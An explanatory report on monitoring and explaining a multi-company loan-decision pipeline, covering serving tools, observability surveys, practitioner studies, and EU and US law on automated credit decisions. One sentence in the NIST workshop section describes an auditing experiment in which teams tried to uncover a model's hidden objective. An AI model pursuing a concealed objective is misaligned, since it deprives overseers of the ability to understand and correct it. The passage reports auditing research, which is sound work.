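The loan pipeline almost fits this scheme. A Sequence could clean the form, an Ensemble could request both scores, and a Switch could apply the rules. The risk model is harder to fit because it needs the cleaned row as well as both scores. In KServe 0.18, a step receives either the request that entered its node or the previous step's response. The bank could work around this by adding to the Ensemble a small service that returns the row unchanged, so the combined response contains the row and both scores.

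Writing rules as Switch conditions creates a new way to fail silently. Suppose the bank refuses applicants with a risk above 10%, approves those below 6%, and refers those at 6% or more but below 10%. An applicant at exactly 10% meets none of these conditions, so the graph returns the original request instead of a decision.

KServe sets up logging and explanation for each service, and its overview of a graph's settings lists neither. To join the records of one application, the bank must set the graph to pass the trace ID to every step and set each service's logger to store that ID, as KServe's *Request Header Metadata Logger* shows. The logs then contain the intermediate outputs of every service the bank has set up this way. They may also show which rule applied, because each condition sends the application to a particular service. But if the age rule and the fraud rule lead to the same refusal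 service, the logs won't show which one applied.

KServe retains much of the 2020 design. TrustyAI's *KServe explainer* adds LIME or SHAP explanations to a single service through a separate endpoint. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with Alibi Outlier/Drift Detector* describes a setup that still sends copies of requests to separate detectors.

According to Seldon's *Explainers*, Seldon Core 2, a competing platform, can explain either a single model or a whole pipeline, which it treats as a black box. One available method, anchors, looks for a few facts that keep the output the same whatever the other inputs are. For a refused applicant, the anchor might be "two missed payments and an income below 40,000".

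Such an explanation covers the models and rules together if the rules run inside the pipeline. It doesn't show which component the missed payments acted through. The explainer also can't test changes to the borrowing record, because the credit bureau looks that up itself.

Seldon's *ML data events monitoring* describes a logger that splits batches into single requests, so an employee can select one refused application and ask for an explanation. Older installations may be harder to maintain. Seldon's *Model Explanations* tells users of Seldon Core 1 to use Python 3.7 to build explainers that need training, but that version stopped receiving security fixes in 2023.

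In 2022, Akoush and colleagues at Seldon described effective monitoring and explanation of an entire pipeline as an open research direction. They wanted engineers to be able to search for the cause of a problem across any connected set of components. An explainer for the whole pipeline meets part of that aim. It can show which inputs led to a refusal, but this doesn't identify which component is broken.

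### What other tools record

Other tools start from the data, the model's predictions or the trace. The table combines descriptions from Naveed and colleagues' review and from *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind of tool | Examples | What it records or tests | Help in finding a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI | Speed and errors; drift in a model's inputs and predictions | Feature attributions for one model |
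| Model monitoring platforms | Arize AI, Fiddler | Predictions, input statistics, performance by subgroup | Comparison of subgroups |
| Data monitoring platforms | Monte Carlo, Datadog | Statistics of tables, details of data-processing jobs | A graph of how tables depend on each other |
| Data assertion frameworks | Great Expectations, deequ | Whether data meet written conditions | The condition that failed |
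| Drift libraries | Evidently, NannyML, Alibi Detect | Drift, outliers or estimated accuracy in data the engineer supplies | The measurement that changed |
| Tracing tools for language models | Arize Phoenix, LangSmith | Searches, model calls and tool calls | Traces for a person to read |

The tracing tools routinely record intermediate outputs. A drift library can test any intermediate output, but an engineer has to collect it first. A cloud monitor attached to the bank's risk model would detect drift in the fraud and credit scores, because both are inputs to that model, but it wouldn't detect that the cleaning code had filled in a missing value.

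None of these tools is designed to measure how much each raw input contributed to a loan decision that uses several models. They also do not normally record which business rule decided a case. Rules in an assertion framework, such as "age must be between 0 and 120", only test data. The bank itself has to add the rule's ID to the record if it wants to analyse a business rule such as "refuse if under 21".

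Tools in the same category can differ in how much of the pipeline they cover. Among open-source tools, Naveed and colleagues report that Google's TensorFlow Data Validation covers only the preprocessing layer, while Evidently covers preprocessing, inference and agents. Among the subscription services, Observe concentrates on agents and the underlying servers, and Braintrust covers inference, agents and the application.

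*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) argues that no existing system connects signals from a language model with signals from the hardware it runs on. If the model's confidence in an answer is low, the question may be hard, or the graphics processor may be short of memory. An engineer would need both kinds of signal to tell which.

The example is good, but the evidence for the general claim is thin. Sisodia, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, compared five chosen research papers and one of Sisodia's own systems, and did not survey commercial products.

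### A review of 94 sources

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues is much broader. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, screened 6,860 distinct results, and followed citations to and from the ones they kept. They ended up with 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and 57 were "gray literature" (material published outside academic journals and conferences). Of those 57, 39 were websites for monitoring tools.

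None of the 94 sources covers all five layers of a production system, and only eight cover four. The lack of a source covering all five is partly due to how the layers are defined. The loan pipeline has no agentic layer, so the bank would need coverage of only the other four.

Even the figure of eight overstates the choice of tools, since five of the eight are commercial products (Arize AI, Coralogix, Dynatrace, New Relic and Superwise) and at least two are studies of practitioners. Naveed and colleagues relied on each source's description of itself and did not test the products. A product could cover four layers with four separate dashboards and still not trace a wrong refusal to the table that caused it.

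The evidence that these tools work is weak. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Eight of those nine are academic publications, while 42 of the 45 without a formal evaluation are gray literature.

Vendors often report how widely their products are used rather than how much they help. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Sentry, which monitors software errors, says that over 600 engineers at Anthropic use it and that incident resolution became 20–30% faster. The last figure does describe a benefit, but Naveed and colleagues list it among the claims made without a formal evaluation.

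Few companies publish experiments on their product pages, so a missing evaluation doesn't mean that a tool fails. But the bank can't learn from these pages how many real faults a tool would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. This problem is worst for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources are gray literature.

The review also compares the difficulties that sources report with those that existing approaches address.

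| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which component caused a fault | 31 | Only a few |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between monitoring goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Late or missing labels | 15 | 8 |
| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling real drift from ordinary variation | 9 | 18 |
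| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |

An approach counts as addressing a difficulty if it deals with any part of it, so the last column overstates coverage. For example, 18 sources address drift, but only two monitor changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the changes a bank most needs to know about in a recession.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that a vendor can build a drift test for one table without knowing the rest of a customer's pipeline. But to find the cause of a fault, a tool needs records from every component that might be responsible and a map of how the components connect.

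The review finds that software now runs most tests and sends most alerts, but people still choose what to measure and investigate the causes of problems. The automatic responses are mainly guardrails, which block unacceptable outputs, and retraining, and neither requires identifying what went wrong.

Retraining can reduce performance if the cause was temporary. A practitioner told Leest and colleagues that when a short-lived event affects the training data, the retrained model adapts to it and performs worse once the pattern disappears.

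### What practitioners record

Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They count seven organisations in their conclusion, but two of the groups were different teams at the same bank. The participants described real incidents and how they had investigated them.

| What the team records | Sessions, out of seven |
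|---|---|
| Statistics of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Statistics of the inputs the model receives | 5 |
| Statistics of the actions taken, such as how often the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses | 4 |
| Statistics of the source tables | 2 |
| A graph of the data transformations | 2 |
| The version of the decision rules | 1 |

Coverage was best around the model and worst at the two ends of the pipeline. Yet the most common failures were faults in the data, which six of the seven groups reported. Teams often noticed such a fault only after it had reached the model. One team investigated a sudden fall in the number of predictions and found that a feature was arriving empty from upstream.

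A graph of the pipeline's transformations could save a lot of time. One team that had such a graph saw where its number of cases had dropped and quickly identified the filter responsible. Another team, without one, spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in source data collection. The incidents happened at different companies, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

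The information needed for a diagnosis often existed but was in the wrong place. One team recorded every version of its configuration, but nothing automatically compared the date of a change with the date of a shift in the predictions, so an engineer had to think to check.

Business rules were a particular weakness. One participant estimated that their organisation had about a hundred times as many rules as models. Another said that different teams managed the rules that ran before, after and between their team's models. Mistakes in these rules are hard to detect because a badly chosen setting can be technically valid, so the system runs normally but takes the wrong action.

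Where written checks were missing, five of the groups relied on colleagues or customers who knew the business to notice strange results. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." This can work well for obvious mistakes, but it leaves no record that software could use the next time.

Some teams also let the model make predictions for a small group of cases but took no action on them, so they could observe outcomes that their own decisions would have hidden. Other teams couldn't do this because of regulation or the risk of losses.

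None of the participants in Leest and colleagues' study used causal graphs to attribute drift in live systems, although researchers have proposed such methods for years. The study also cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or only ones built in-house. The study's own sample is small, and its findings rely on participants' accounts of their work rather than an inspection of their dashboards.

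### The case for covering only part of a pipeline

Vendors and practitioners leave parts of a pipeline unmonitored because monitoring costs money, more monitors produce more alerts, and different teams look after different components.

It is reasonable to limit the measurements that take the most time or money. An explainer that runs the entire pipeline thousands of times for each decision is too slow to use on every application, and withholding action from a group of customers can lose a company money. Overhead is a weaker reason for not recording what one component passes to the next, because a few numbers and a rule ID take up little space. The review also found more sources that describe ways to reduce monitoring overhead than sources that describe it as a problem.

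The objection about alerts has more evidence. Two of the focus groups reported that extensive monitoring produced many false alarms, and Naveed and colleagues conclude that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more work without improving the response. But a team can record a measurement without sending an alert.

One of the focus groups reduced its false alarms by treating a shift as important only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. If two independent signals each raise a false alarm on 5% of days, both will do so on only one day in 400. The team needs records from two points in the pipeline to compare these signals, which is a reason to record more of the pipeline. The method would miss a fault that affects only one signal, such as an error in a rule after the model.

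Teams also divide the work. *MLOps* (Faubel and Schmid, 2024) describes a carmaker where separate teams manage the machine learning tools, the storage and the hardware. In the focus groups, data engineers usually checked the tables, machine learning engineers checked the model, and analysts watched the decisions. Each team can reasonably choose the tool that suits its work.

This arrangement fails when a fault crosses from one team's component to another's. In Leest and colleagues' sessions, a team with only a downstream alarm couldn't tell whether it had found a serious fault or a harmless change, and a team with only an upstream alarm couldn't tell whether the problem affected any decisions. To solve this, the teams' records need common identifiers, which Naveed and colleagues also recommend. The teams can still use different products.

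In controlled tests on language-model agents, full traces made it much easier to find the faulty step than outputs alone did, which supports recording more of the pipeline. It is less certain that this holds for a bank's pipeline in live use, because few studies have evaluated monitoring there.

The bank could run its own test by introducing faults into a copy of its pipeline, a method Naveed and colleagues propose for evaluating tools. It could send incomes in cents, give applicants each other's credit scores and change the cut-off in a rule. Engineers who don't know which fault is present could then look for it, first with the bank's existing monitors and then with records from every component. Comparing how many faults they find each way, and how quickly, would show how much the extra records help.

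## Pipelines that cross organisations, and what the law requires

The bank can put deliberate faults into a copy of its own components, but not into the credit bureau's. It also can't inspect the bureau's model or stop the bureau from changing it. When a pipeline runs through several companies, each one holds only part of the record of a decision.

Suppose an AI laboratory runs the language model that reads incomes from applicants' payslip photographs, and the bank sends it requests over the internet. The table shows what each company would normally know about one refusal.

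| Company | Knows | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | The borrowing record, the scoring model and its version, the score it sent | The bank's other inputs, its limits and its decision |
| AI laboratory | The model and its server settings and, for a time, the photograph and the answer | Whether the income was right, and what the bank did with it |
| Bank | The form, the income and score it received, its own risk estimate, the rule that fired, any later repayments | How the other two companies' models produced their outputs |

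The applicant sees none of these records but knows the true income. If the language model reads an income of 3,000 as 800, the laboratory has no reason to doubt the answer, and the number looks ordinary to the bank. The applicant could spot the mistake at once if the refusal letter included the 800.

### Changes that suppliers don't announce

A supplier can change its component without telling the bank. The laboratory may update the model but keep its name, and the bureau may recalibrate its scores. Faults can reach the bank in the same way, as Equifax's coding error did in 2022.

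The bank can test the laboratory's model from outside, for example by sending it the same 200 payslips with known incomes every week. If the model used to misread 4 of them and now misreads 12, it has probably changed, even if the reported name is the same.

This doesn't work for the bureau, because a changed score may only reflect a change in the applicant's borrowing record. The bank can compare the scores of similar applicants over time, but a better test would be for the bureau to send both old and new scores for a month before switching to the new ones.

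That requires the bureau's cooperation, so the bank should ask for it in the contract. Suppliers can reasonably object to long notice periods, because a laboratory with thousands of customers can't delay an urgent security fix until all of them have tested it. They have less reason to object to putting a version number on every response, which would replace the two entries marked "Unknown" in the loan trace.

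### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected complaints of this kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

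Some participants couldn't see what happened to their data after it left them. One said of outside suppliers' applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Likewise, a 2024 transparency study that Rao and colleagues cite found that developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor this and report back. Participants also asked which measurements companies should pass up and down the supply chain, and where to report faulty model behaviour that doesn't involve a security flaw.

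Even willing companies may be unable to share their logs, because the logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, or because a supplier may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Without access to the relevant data, diagnosis can be impossible. In one experiment the report describes, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed.

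Participants said it was difficult to log what happens across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of a system run separately. One of the papers adds that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant. This matters less for the bank than the lack of a shared identifier, because a loan decision has a fixed order of steps.

The participants' quotations are anonymous and come from notes, so they show that these difficulties exist but not how common they are. The report also concentrates on generative AI. Relatively few remarks and papers dealt with infrastructure, which includes logging, perhaps because logging causes less trouble or because few people who run servers came to the workshops.

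### When a score counts as a decision

European and US law mostly regulate decisions and whole systems rather than individual models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. That person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". When a pipeline spans several companies, it isn't obvious which one made the decision and so must provide that information.

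The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

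If the law counted only the lender's refusal as a decision, the loan applicant could not have obtained a full explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't have the information. The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score as an automated decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

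The fraud score in the loan pipeline seems to meet this test, because the bank refuses everyone who scores above 70. The ruling concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning should apply.

It is less clear whether the bureau must explain the credit score. In the loan trace, raising the applicant's score from 640 to 700 would not have prevented the refusal. If most refusals are like this one, the bank doesn't draw strongly on the score, and the bureau may owe no explanation. The gap that the Court closed for simple chains could therefore reopen as banks add more inputs of their own.

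The bureau can't tell whether its score is decisive, because only the bank can re-run its decisions with different scores. Suppose the bank re-ran 1,000 refused applications, giving each applicant a typical approved applicant's score. If 900 were then approved, the bank would clearly be relying on the score, and if only 20 were, it would not. The Court set no threshold for the cases in between.

### What the explanation has to contain

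A later case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The assessment had found that she could not afford even €10 a month, but the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

The Austrian court handling the case appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose at a minimum:

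- the customer's personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice held, without adopting this list, that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet that standard, and the complexity of a system doesn't remove the duty to explain. She must be able to tell which of her data the system used. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

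This last suggestion is a counterfactual, and in the loan pipeline neither the bureau nor the bank could calculate it alone. Suppose the applicant asks whether the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payments. The bureau can work out that the score would have been 700 instead of 640, and the bank can work out that it would still have refused the loan at 700. If the bureau reports only the change in score, the applicant will probably conclude that the missed payments caused the refusal.

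The bank needs only one number from the bureau to answer the question correctly: what the score would have been without the missed payments. Sharing attributions for every input would mean exchanging much more. But the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerned how the company reached its credit profile, so a bureau could probably comply by explaining its score without explaining the lender's decision.

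The words "actually applied" also mean that if the bureau replaces its model after a refusal, it has to keep the old version, or at least enough of that version's results to explain the scores it sent. An explanation from the new model may be wrong. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the result it had given the customer.

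### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. It also distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. The bank is both the provider and the deployer of its risk model.

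| Article | Duty | What the loan pipeline could supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging | Separate logs from the bank and the bureau | A shared identifier to join them |
| 13 | The provider gives deployers the information they need to interpret the output | The bureau's guide to its scores | The reasons for one applicant's score |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls | The bank's own trace | The bureau's and the laboratory's logs |
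| 72 | The provider monitors the system throughout its life | Repayment records | Outcomes for refused applicants |
| 86 | The deployer explains its decision | The risk estimate and the rule that fired | The facts behind the score of 640 |

*Article 13*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Its instructions must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But a bureau that runs its own model and sells only the scores could argue that it is the deployer and the bank is only a customer. If that argument held, Article 13 would not require the bureau to give the bank any of this information.

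The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The retention period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months is too short for a two-year loan, so this requirement is a good argument for keeping the main figures longer. The same article lets banks meet their monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, so it may not lead them to monitor anything new.

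The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to requiring monitoring of a whole pipeline, because providers must analyse "the interaction with other AI systems" where relevant. The bureau can compare its scores with repayments, which lenders commonly report to bureaus, but to analyse the interaction it would also need the bank's estimates and decisions. Under Article 72, deployers may provide such data but don't have to.

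The official template for monitoring plans is late. *Chapter IX*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. According to a Council of the European Union document, the Commission then proposed dropping the prescribed plan. The final compromise requires only guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties for credit systems begin.

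When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". For a refusal based on the risk model, the explanation should include the bank's 10% limit as well as the model's estimate. An applicant refused only because of the fraud score may have no right to an explanation under this article, since fraud detection isn't high-risk.

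Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR may already cover a fully automated refusal, so Article 86 adds most when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer refuses an applicant whose risk the model put at 8%, the bank has to explain how that estimate affected the decision, which it can do only if it has a record of the officer's review.

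### When the AI Act's duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Articles 12, 13 and 26. They will apply to credit systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter, which the regulation didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, therefore lists Article 72 as applying to some product systems since 2 August 2026. This is hard to reconcile with another provision of the same regulation, under which a high-risk system already in use when the postponed duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate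 deadline. On that wording, the duties in Articles 72 and 86 don't yet apply to a bank's current loan system, and may never apply if its design stays the same.

It is unclear whether a new scoring model at the bureau would count as a significant change to the bank's system. If it did, the bank could acquire new legal duties because of a change it didn't know about.

Article 25 may help more with such changes than any of the duties in the table. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The bank could use this agreement to get version numbers, advance notice and a shared trace ID. Under a change the European Union has now made, breaches of this requirement can lead to a fine. The requirement, too, will apply to credit systems from December 2027.

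### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes the lender responsible for giving specific reasons when it refuses credit. Under the rules that implement the Act, the lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

If the refusal rests even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a separate notice. The lender must disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. It must also tell the applicant that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the bureau's score can itself be the decision.

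The applicant in the loan example might therefore receive one list of the bank's reasons, such as an income too low for the amount requested, and another of the bureau's factors, such as missed payments. According to the CFPB's commentary, the bureau's factors don't count as the lender's reasons. Both lists could be accurate, but the applicant still wouldn't learn that the bank would have refused the loan even if their score had been 700.

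If the score contributed most to the refusal, the bank needs a more specific reason than "credit score". It can look for one in the full credit report, which contains the missed payments but not the weight the bureau gave them.

These duties remain in force because they come from Acts of Congress. In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The warning interprets existing law, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the agency withdrew it.

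### Suppliers' case for secrecy

Suppliers give three main reasons for withholding information: trade secrets, gaming and security.

A scoring formula can be valuable, and detailed explanations can reveal it. If a score is a weighted sum of nine inputs plus a constant, ten applicants with sufficiently different records could calculate the nine weights and the constant by pooling their exact inputs and scores. The Austrian expert's list would have revealed the formula directly.

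The Dun & Bradstreet ruling protects against much of this, because an explanation doesn't have to contain the formula. A company that believes even the required information would reveal a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A competitor with the formula would still lack the bureau's borrowing records, which are probably harder to replace.

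The risk of gaming depends on the component. If the fraud vendor revealed that a newly activated phone number raises the score, fraudsters would use older numbers and the signal would lose its value. But a borrower who learns that missed payments count, and then pays on time, becomes a safer customer. The vendor therefore has a stronger case for secrecy than the bureau, though borrowers can also manipulate some inputs to a credit score without becoming safer customers.

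Security is a good reason to limit bulk access to logs and explanations, especially since researchers have reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values. The security case for withholding a version number, or the response time of a call the bank itself made, is weak because neither contains anyone else's personal data.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. A participant in the NIST workshops said that some parties have an incentive to withhold "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy to avoid giving its customer more information, even though what it had already told her contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that hides such a contradiction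 would not let them do so.

Deciding each dispute separately is fairer than a blanket rule, but it is slow. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court's ruling on what the company had to tell the customer came more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour. A regulator could speed up later requests by examining a bureau's model once and deciding in advance what the bureau must disclose to every applicant. The bureau would then have to report each new version of its model, and these reports would create the record of changes that its customers now lack.
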